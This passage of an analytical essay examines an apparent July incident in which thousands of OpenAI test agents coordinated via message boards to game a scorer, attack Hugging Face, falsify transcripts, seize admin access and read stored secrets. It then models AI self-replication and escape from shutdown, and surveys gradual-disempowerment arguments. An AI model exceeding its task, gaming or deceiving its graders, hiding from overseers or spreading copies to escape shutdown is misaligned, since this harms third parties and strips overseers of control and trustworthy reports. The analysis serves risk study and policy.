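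This fits the conformity experiments, in which stubborn agents changed a group only because the others could see their choices. An agent that stays out without saying so doesn't change the majority that others see. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% on 11 July. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

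That is still weak evidence of a tipping point. The increase began when an agent proved that it could extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents could have responded to this news separately, not because most others had joined. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show agents the same news while varying how many others were already taking part. The attack also ended because many agents stopped and Hugging Face shut out the rest, so nobody knows whether the whole group would have stopped on its own.

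No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting the problem wasn't their job. Others thought they had no way to report it, but did not look for one. OpenAI could make reporting easier by giving agents a reporting channel, but that would not help with agents that think reporting is someone else's job.

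### What made the coordination possible?

At least four conditions contributed, none especially unusual. The agents were mostly copies of one model, they shared an unintended channel, many had impossible tasks, and a single trick could have helped them all.

The agents probably found it easier to communicate because they were copies. The first message on the main board was so terse that an outsider would have struggled to follow it, but other agents understood it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same or similar models, and working on similar tasks, already share much of the context they need.

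The agents needed a shared channel to coordinate, but closing one channel did not stop them. After OpenAI replaced the software store and blocked some ways of misusing it, agents soon found other ways to misuse it. Wijk and colleagues saw them communicate in several places besides the main board, including outside OpenAI. The internal model had also been in training while the first board existed, so erasing the board's messages would not remove what the model had learned from using it.

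The strongest numerical evidence is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 22% of the test (198 of 898 tasks). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

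Agents with different tasks worked together because they had a common incentive. They all believed that the same scorer would read their transcripts, so a way to deceive it would have helped them all. If each task had needed a different trick, they would have had less reason to share tricks.

Size alone does not explain the coordination. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the main board. But a larger group is more likely to include at least one agent that sets up a message board, which the others then only have to find. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set one up. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% among 100 agents and about 86% among 20,000.

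In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. But if the share of agents that would start a message board fell similarly, from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a run of 20,000 agents would probably still contain at least one. OpenAI would also need to know how many of the others would join.

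Nobody has published a rerun of the test with one of these conditions removed, so it is unclear which were essential. The problem is probably not limited to one model, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### The compromise of OpenAI's own systems

While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others were working on OpenAI's research systems, where the tests ran. By 13 July, agents had regained administrator access to the software store, and OpenAI did not notice.

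On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's servers. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, such as keys and passwords, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 17:34, an agent solved a test task the way OpenAI had originally intended, by exploiting a flaw in the target software. OpenAI began to stop the runs three minutes later.

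The later group of agents inherited the files that the earlier group had left in storage, even though it ran on a different model. The two groups did not need to run at the same time or exchange messages. Stopping every agent in a group may therefore not be enough if other agents can still find its files.

Cleaning up took much longer than stopping the runs. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and started to rebuild the cluster. OpenAI reported that everything running on the internal model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

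OpenAI reports that none of this affected its products or customers' data, and that the activity in its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues did not examine what happened after 13 July, so there is no independent check on this part of OpenAI's account.

### How reliable is the account?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. Their scope did not include the earlier message boards in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response to the incident.

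OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR's need for good relations with AI companies affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

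The transcripts available on their second visit covered about 30% of the relevant activity, while those on the third covered over 90%. They could link 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in their records.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents' written reasoning about them concerned the scorer, not human readers. The investigators can't rule out better falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

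The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them.

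The timeline and the numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could check them against the records in several ways. The claims about motives are less certain, because they depend on one model's interpretation of what another wrote, and the two may share blind spots.

### Warning shot, loss of control or bad test?

Cotra, speaking personally, regards the incident as a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. In the typical case six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or found an answer file, whereas in July more than 1,000 agents cooperated for days and falsified records. Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks they will probably be capable of it within about six months.

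The comparison with earlier cases is a good reason for concern but a weak basis for a forecast, because it relies on two points and an impression of how far apart they are. The agents also put little effort into hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote waited, tried to get new credentials or told the board, and none saw it as an attack to resist. Cotra would reply that agents able to falsify records for a scorer could also falsify them to deceive people, and nothing in the incident shows that they couldn't.

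Stuart Russell counts the incident among losses of control that have already happened. Others see it mainly as a badly built test. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Heidy Khlaaf similarly objects that people mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy, but draws a harsher conclusion about OpenAI.

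The claim that the system was only following directions is now hard to defend. The instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that they were going beyond their task. But Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the agents did pursue test scores throughout. The impossible tasks account for most of the discussion on the board.

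The incident also can't safely be dismissed as an outlier, since OpenAI's own report describes message boards in May, June and July. Long-running agents will often meet tasks they can't complete, because files go missing and websites go down. The unusual part was how far the agents went, which depended on their abilities and the time they had as well as on the test.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed. This reading best explains why oversight failed. Staff had seen both the message board and the internet access weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI now claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach,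 though nobody outside the company has tested this. It also expects staff to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes.

These readings are compatible, because a bad test can cause a real loss of control that is also a warning. The incident was a temporary loss of control by the UN panel's definition, but still appears to be only a deviation on Apollo's scale. OpenAI had an off switch the whole time, but for most of July did not know that it needed to use the switch. It started to do so five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July.

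## When do shutdown and containment stop working?

OpenAI could stop its agents in July, once it knew what they were doing, because their models ran on its own servers. A developer loses this advantage if an AI system copies itself onto other people's machines.

In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre describes how an AI agent might escape shutdown. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. In his scenario, an agent arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware and either pays the bill or uses the account of a customer who doesn't know it is there. The developer can then no longer switch it off. The cloud company still can, but only if it finds out that the agent exists. If copies were running on 10,000 people's machines, each owner could switch off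 one copy but probably wouldn't know they needed to.

Whether an agent can be shut down also depends on where its model runs. A copy that includes the model's weights needs nothing from the developer. But *Personality self-replicators* points out that an agent built with open-source software such as OpenClaw is defined by a few text files and relies on a language model that can run elsewhere, so it can spread by copying only the files. The essay compares such agents to computer viruses, which are also hard to shut down. The comparison seems right for the files, but a company that hosts the model can refuse to serve the agents if it can tell them apart from ordinary customers.

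### A threshold for survival

Whether a population of copies lasts depends on how fast they appear and how fast people remove them. Suppose each copy produces new ones at a rate of r a day, and people remove each copy at a rate of d a day. A copy then lasts 1/d days on average. The number of new copies it makes in that time is its reproduction number:

R = r/d

Epidemiologists use the same quantity, R, for infections. With invented rates of r = 0.3 and d = 0.2, a copy lasts five days and makes 1.5 others on average, so R is 1.5. The population tends to grow if R is above 1, and it always dies out eventually if R is 1 or less.

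Even when R is above 1, a small population may die out by chance. The probability q that one copy and all its descendants disappear follows in three steps:

1. Either someone removes the copy before it reproduces, with probability d/(r + d), or it reproduces first, with probability r/(r + d). Here those are 40% and 60%.
2. If it reproduces first, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability q². So q = 0.4 + 0.6q².
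3. The solutions are 1 and 0.67, or in general 1 and d/r. The smaller one applies when R is above 1.

A single copy therefore has a 67% chance of dying out. The chance that n independent copies all die out is (d/r)ⁿ, or about 2% for ten copies.

Delay makes containment even harder. If people remove copies from the start, the population grows about 2.7-fold in ten days on average, compared with about twentyfold if nobody removes any during that time. OpenAI took about ten days in July to get the alert that led to its investigation, although its agents were not copying themselves.

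R = 1 is an exact threshold, but the population can grow slowly after crossing it. At R = 1.05, with d still 0.2, it takes 69 days to double. This is a control threshold rather than a tipping point, because the copies decline again if defenders push R back below 1.

That changes if defenders can remove only a fixed number of copies a day, say 300. With r = 0.3, a population of 900 produces 270 new copies a day and shrinks, while one of 1,100 produces 330 and keeps growing. The tipping point is 1,000 copies, and a group of 60 would pass it after ten days without removal.

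### What the model leaves out

Suppose the copies can get into K machines. As these machines fill up, more attempts are wasted on ones that already have a copy, so in the simplest version the copying rate falls to r(1 − n/K) when n copies are running. Growth stops when this rate equals d, at n = K(1 − 1/R). With R = 1.5, the copies would level off at a third of the available machines.

Traditional botnets, networks of devices controlled remotely through malware, cost their operators little to run. AI agents also need models and computing power, according to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organisation, in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). A copy of an agent that rents a machine for $20 a day and earns $15 can't cover its own costs or pay for another copy.

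Once defenders understand how a copy got into one machine, they can often protect similar machines, which lowers r. But the copies might also improve. In an Anthropic experiment described in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, copies of a model passed notes to their successors, which got better at setting up the model on new machines.

The 2% figure also assumes that the ten copies survive or disappear independently. If they all depend on one company's model, and that company has a 50% chance of noticing them and cutting them off, the chance that all ten disappear is at least 50%.

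### How close are AI systems to copying themselves?

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. They warned that limits on a system's capabilities could become much harder to set once it had this ability.

The UK AI Security Institute separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate, using a closed environment with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying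 to replicate. The institute also cautions that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all may still fail to combine them.

If replication took five steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But a model that fails on one machine can try another, and ten attempts would give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, though each failure would also give someone a chance to notice.

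Experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can break into computers and copy itself onto them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, from June, describes a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help, driven by a language model that needs only one graphics processor. In an isolated virtual network, individual copies were fragile, but the population was resilient because other copies kept trying until an attack succeeded. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study from Palisade Research, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents. Outside experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known methods than about AI acting on its own.

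In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic examined whether AI models could also self-replicate on cheap household devices. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test, the much larger GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*).

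But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, not a copy of itself, on devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the task without GLM-5.2's help. So the models that can replicate reliably are still too big for cheap devices.

Zhou and Freeman project that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on an index of general ability, so a model could reach the required score and still be bad at replicating. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories, told Engadget he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models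 could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*.

The same research gives a rough idea of r. Zhou and Freeman estimate that on cheap TV boxes, the model with 9 billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new machine, and a model with 26 billion would need 71 to 150 hours. The invented rate of 0.3 copies a day equals one copy every 80 hours, which is within the larger model's range.

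Slow copying offers little protection if removal is slower, because R is also the time a copy survives divided by the time it takes to make another. If a TV box stayed infected for 30 days because nobody checked it, these set-up times would give an R of about 5 to 26. The true figure would be lower, because copies would also need time to find and enter new devices, and many attempts would fail.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. The copies would work at the same time, so the elapsed time could be much shorter. If their number doubled every 28 hours, they would reach two million in 25 days, assuming that every attempt worked and nobody removed any copies.

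A better reason for doubt is that such a population could do little. In the Anthropic tests, 15 TV boxes working together ran the larger model at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds. At that rate, two million devices would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Copies that got into data centres would have much more, but data centres usually have staff looking after them.

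### What happened to earlier worms and botnets?

The Mirai malware infected over 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at over 600,000 that November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese article *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). An attack using infected devices disrupted Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites, and made Amazon, PayPal and other services unavailable to many people in the US and Europe. Mirai's operators did this with devices such as home routers and cameras, without controlling most of the internet.

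Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that a later botnet grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to over 10 million in 2025, when Google announced that it had dismantled the botnet. At that rate, it would have doubled roughly every three or four months. In March 2026, US, German and Canadian authorities acted together against four botnets that had infected over three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers.

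These cases show that people can break up botnets even when they reach millions of devices, but takedowns do not always last. US authorities stopped the operator of one botnet in August 2025, but the machines it had controlled were still vulnerable. Rival criminals rushed to capture up to 95,000 of them, and one rival, Aisuru, took more than a quarter.

AI could make takedowns harder by removing the operator. A conventional botnet usually takes orders from someone the police can arrest or from servers they can seize. Copies of an AI that made their own decisions would need neither. But Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, doubts that a real AI botnet would work this way. He expects it to put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, which would give defenders something to cut off.

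Bailey also notes that Mirai already infected many types of device, although people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. AI might automate that work. He thinks this would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without creating a new kind of attack. In the model, K would grow because more types of device would be within reach, and r might rise too.

### Could a swarm take over the internet by September 2027?

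In a 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a "persistent botnet" to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the forecast, in which he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

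Amodei gave few details, but his forecast depends on at least four conditions. Agents must be able to break into a very wide range of systems. They must have some reason to spread and resist removal. They must find enough computing power that no one can cut off. And they must copy themselves faster than people can remove them, even after defenders start working together.

The July incident is some evidence for the first of these, though OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. It is weak evidence for the second, because the agents were pursuing test scores, and those quoted by Wijk and colleagues did not treat being cut off as an attack to resist. A criminal could give agents a motive to resist. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen some attackers switch to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards.

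Computing power is a bigger obstacle. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that agents would need human help to get much more of it because advanced chips are scarce. Lee says that a company hosting a model can cut agents off, and that attackers who use open models still have to pay for computing. He calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", but it would be weaker if the agents ran on stolen computing power, as Zhou and Freeman's would.

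Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia, argues that the internet's diversity protects it, because there is "no central switch to flip" and no single operating system to attack. This is a strong argument against a literal takeover. Misra speaks of billions of devices, so even 10 million would be less than 1% of the internet. But the lack of a central switch also makes it harder to remove copies of an AI system that have already spread.

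A literal takeover by September 2027 looks unlikely, since it would require rapid progress on computing power as well as on hacking. A smaller disaster is much more plausible. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an incident "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attacker. Agents that compromised a few widely used suppliers could plausibly cause billions of dollars in damage.

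Amodei's forecast is hard to test because it is about what a swarm "could" do, so the absence of a takeover won't prove that none was possible. The best confirmation would be an AI-run botnet on millions of devices that needed no hosted model and kept growing for a month after a coordinated takedown. A test in which agents, without help, gained access to many kinds of well-defended machines and kept it for weeks would also be strong evidence.

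The forecast would look wrong if the best models, tested with their safeguards off, still lost machines faster than they gained them on realistic networks in September 2027. Zhou and Freeman's projection provides an earlier check. If no small model can complete even their simplified test by mid-2027, small models will be well behind that projection, though this would not rule out a swarm running on larger models. If a criminal botnet collapsed when a company cut off its access to a model, that would show that agents are dangerous but not that they can persist.

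Large outages alone do not confirm the forecast. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, but also said he was 98% certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that explanations included a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity, and that there was no evidence of malicious AI.

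### What would an emergency shutdown cost?

A single large takedown does not change R. Suppose a takedown removes 99.9% of two million copies, with r = 0.3 and d = 0.2 as before. The remaining 2,000 would grow back to two million in about 69 days. If defenders instead doubled d to 0.4 and kept it there, the population would shrink, but it would take about 145 days to fall to one copy. An emergency plan therefore needs both a quick response and a way to keep R below 1 for months.

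The main options differ in what they change and who bears the cost:

| Measure | Effect on the copies | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops its own runs | Removes every copy on its servers | Interrupts legitimate work and misses copies elsewhere |
| Company cuts off a hosted model | Stops agents that rely on it | May cut off honest customers, and does not affect downloaded models |
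| Internet providers isolate infected customers | Raises d and lowers r | Some people lose access by mistake |
| Governments require safer devices | Lowers r and K | Takes years to reach devices already in use |
| Operators disconnect whole networks | Cuts copies off from new machines | Stops essential services, and copies may survive |

Anthropic favours two of these measures, Engadget reports. Internet providers would tell customers when their devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites, an approach that worked well against Mirai. Governments would set security rules for devices, as the UK did when it banned easily guessed default passwords. Both measures would be useful even if AI worms never appeared, which is a good reason to start with them.

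Isolating customers still requires accurate detection. If 1% of 50 million households have an infected device, a provider whose test catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other households will isolate 500,000 infected households and 495,000 clean ones. Some people in those households will be working from home or relying on an internet-connected alarm.

Safeguards inside open-weight models can't replace these measures. Canal told Engadget that developers have nothing robust enough to stop someone from turning such a model into a worm.

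Disconnecting whole networks is the most drastic option and probably the worst. The 2024 outage gives an idea of the damage this could do by interrupting computer systems in many industries at once. The disconnection would also have to be very thorough, because any copies still running on their machines could start spreading again when the connection returned.

Stix and colleagues recommend wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, along with giving AI systems only the permissions they need. Plans that are easy to activate will produce more false alarms, but acting on every alarm can still cost less than waiting for proof. Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real. Acting at once costs $10 million, plus $20 million to remove the system's copies if the alarm is real, for an expected cost of $11 million. Waiting ten days for proof costs nothing if the alarm is false.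 If it is real, there are twenty times as many copies to remove, at a cost of $400 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $20 million, $9 million more than acting at once.

After several false alarms, staff may stop following this reasoning and assume that the next alarm is false too. OpenAI's staff let its test continue after the alert in June. The decision also gets harder as the cost of a shutdown rises. In the example, waiting becomes cheaper once an immediate shutdown costs more than $19 million, and a firm that depends on its agents for daily work could easily lose that much.

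## Can control be lost without any system trying to take it?

A firm that depends on its agents too much to switch them off has lost some control over them, even if every agent would obey an order to shut down. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. This is passive loss of control, and three well-known arguments describe how it could spread from single firms to a whole society.

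### When the measure replaces the goal

The first part of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure in which no system seeks power. Christiano argues that machine learning, which relies on trial and error, is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

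Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. One set of agents prevents 10% of burglaries, so reports fall to 540. Another set makes reporting so tedious that 30% of the victims who would have reported a burglary give up, so reports fall to 420. If the city judges its agents by reported burglaries, it will keep the second set.

At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to get harder in stages:

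1. The systems become so complex that people can't work out better measures themselves. They give that job to AI as well, and judge the results by yet another measure.
2. Attempts at large reforms run into millions of systems that each pursue a simple target, and their combined effect works against the change.
3. People really are getting richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

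Somewhere in this process people become unable to reverse course, but Christiano doubts there will be "any discrete point" at which everyone recognises the loss.

The argument depends on independent checks failing too. The city could compare reported burglaries with insurance claims, or ask a random sample of residents. Those checks would catch the agents with poor targets unless the insurers and pollsters also relied on such agents.

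In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the essay made the outcome sound too peaceful, because AI systems would still end up controlling the means of force. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would follow in the cases that went badly, perhaps about a year later. Shulman also thought the stage before the takeover was unstable. People who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, slow loss of control is a short transitional stage. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

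### Companies that no longer need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which agents perform its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

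In Critch's main story, the process is competition to produce more:

1. Companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies that don't buy it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, because they can agree deals faster than companies run by people.
3. Some of them learn to write their own software and build their own machines, until the group needs nothing from companies outside it. Critch calls this group a production web.
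4. Its goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered, and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they rely on the companies for basic needs.

In one version, people can't reverse course once shutting down the production web would require governments to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

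Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate quickly enough to keep up, and the outcome is the same each time. If that is right, shutting down or realigning one company would achieve little, because the pressure to compete would lead another to take its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce that pressure as well as improve the agents.

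The story involves more resistance than it first appears to. By the end, the companies' facilities are "well-defended", so someone or something must have decided to defend them. The story also depends on companies being able to mine, build and repair everything they use without human workers, which is a much bigger step than automating management.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They think these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of US output has gone to labour for over a century.

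If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use them instead of people. People then have less influence over both. Strikes can't put pressure on a company that has no workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens' consent.

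Problems in the economy, culture and the state can also worsen one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Even a sensible remedy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people become more dependent on the government even as it needs them less.

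Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They don't give a threshold at which the process becomes irreversible, and they list finding such tipping points as a research question. Automated police and armies would be an important step toward irreversibility. Rulers have always needed soldiers who could refuse an order, and protest has always carried some threat of revolt. If a state no longer had to fear either, it could permanently ignore its citizens.

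Owning shares in the AI companies would not guarantee that people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families remained comfortable for generations, which is far from absolute disempowerment.

### Would people let this happen?

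Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in gradual scenarios only makes matters worse, and that workers, voters and governments in these scenarios hardly fight back. In England, textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has so far included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a writers' strike that won limits on AI use. The people whose jobs are at risk this time are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

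The omission is real, but the history supports both sides. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and the looms stayed. Jedlička also expects groups that live off AI to defend it, which would make reversal harder.

Jedlička's other objection seems stronger. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control, but the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions and will probably adopt AI at different speeds. Countries that moved slowly could see what went wrong elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that cautious countries will fall behind economically, so the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. This is plausible if full automation brings a large and lasting advantage, but much less so if it brings frequent disasters.

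*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on politics instead, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could formally keep these powers but have little influence in practice. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement because using it is slow and expensive, its staff lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the next decision.

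*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a similar doubt about institutions in mathematical form. Legal rights and contracts protect people only while

D + C > S

where D is how much the AI depends on people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and S is the share of resources that people need. (The letters are added here for brevity.) If S is 10, D is 7 and C is 5, the protection holds. If D falls to 3, it fails, though no law has changed. The result applies to an AI that wants what people have, so it describes something closer to a takeover than the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. A law that still bound the AI would protect people, but they would then have to trust whoever or whatever enforced it.

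Other critics question whether handing over decisions would be bad. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, from 2025, suggests that aligned AI might make far better decisions than people and could increase their effective control. This fits Chin and colleagues' goal-based definition of control. For example, a patient can get what they want by letting a good surgeon operate. But patients can refuse an operation or change surgeons, and the worry about gradual disempowerment is mainly that people would lose such options.

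The same critique suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear, whereas with a coup or takeover it may be too late once the danger is obvious. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but whether there is enough depends on how much people would lose by stopping.

### The dependence threshold

People reach a dependence threshold when stopping the agents would cause more disruption than those in charge will accept, so nobody shuts them down even though the off switch still works.

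In the earlier example of an emergency alarm, waiting for proof became the cheaper choice once an immediate shutdown cost more than $19 million. Suppose that the firm's agents do work worth $2 million a day, and that a shutdown lasts 20 days while engineers check the system. Staff who remember how to do the work, along with some older software, can cover 90% of it at first. Each year the firm loses a fifth of this remaining capacity as people leave, forget their skills or retire old systems. The cost of a shutdown is then

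20 × $2 million × (1 − share of the work that the fallback can cover)

| Years since the agents took over | Share the fallback can cover | Cost of a 20-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $4.0 million |
| 1 | 72% | $11.2 million |
| 2 | 58% | $17.0 million |
| 3 | 46% | $21.6 million |
| 5 | 29% | $28.2 million |

The cost rises smoothly and crosses the $19 million line after about two years and five months, when the firm's decision switches abruptly from stopping to waiting. Its agents haven't changed in number, ability or behaviour, so no test of them would show that anything had happened.

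Maintaining the fallback would prevent this. With 90% coverage, responding to an alarm costs $5 million on average, including the cost of removing copies if the alarm is real. Without maintenance, the best option by year five is to wait, which costs $20 million on average, so a maintained fallback saves $15 million per alarm. Maintenance is therefore worth up to $15 million a year to a firm that expects one alarm a year, but only $1.5 million a year if it expects one every ten years. After several years without an alarm, managers may see no reason to pay anything. Competitors that have already retired their fallbacks will have lower costs. If much of the damage from a real emergency would fall on other people, the firm has even less reason to prepare.

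Crossing this threshold does not make the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, which requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. The firm in the example can no longer stop its agents in an emergency, but it could hire and train people for two years and then withdraw the agents with little disruption.

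A society could also lose that ability if nobody was left who could teach the old skills. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could also stop them from reversing the change. Having no alternative is enough for a dependence threshold, even if every worker would obey.

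In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual, because useful technologies spread only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it.

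This is a strong objection to the scenario in which a production web forms within a few years. It is a weaker objection to the concern about dependence, because dependence can grow while adoption stands still, as it does in the table. Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice the problem, but people could forget how to work without agents in the meantime. The outcome will depend on whether the new jobs in controlling AI keep people able to do the work themselves, rather than only approve what agents do.

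### Accidents that outrun any decision

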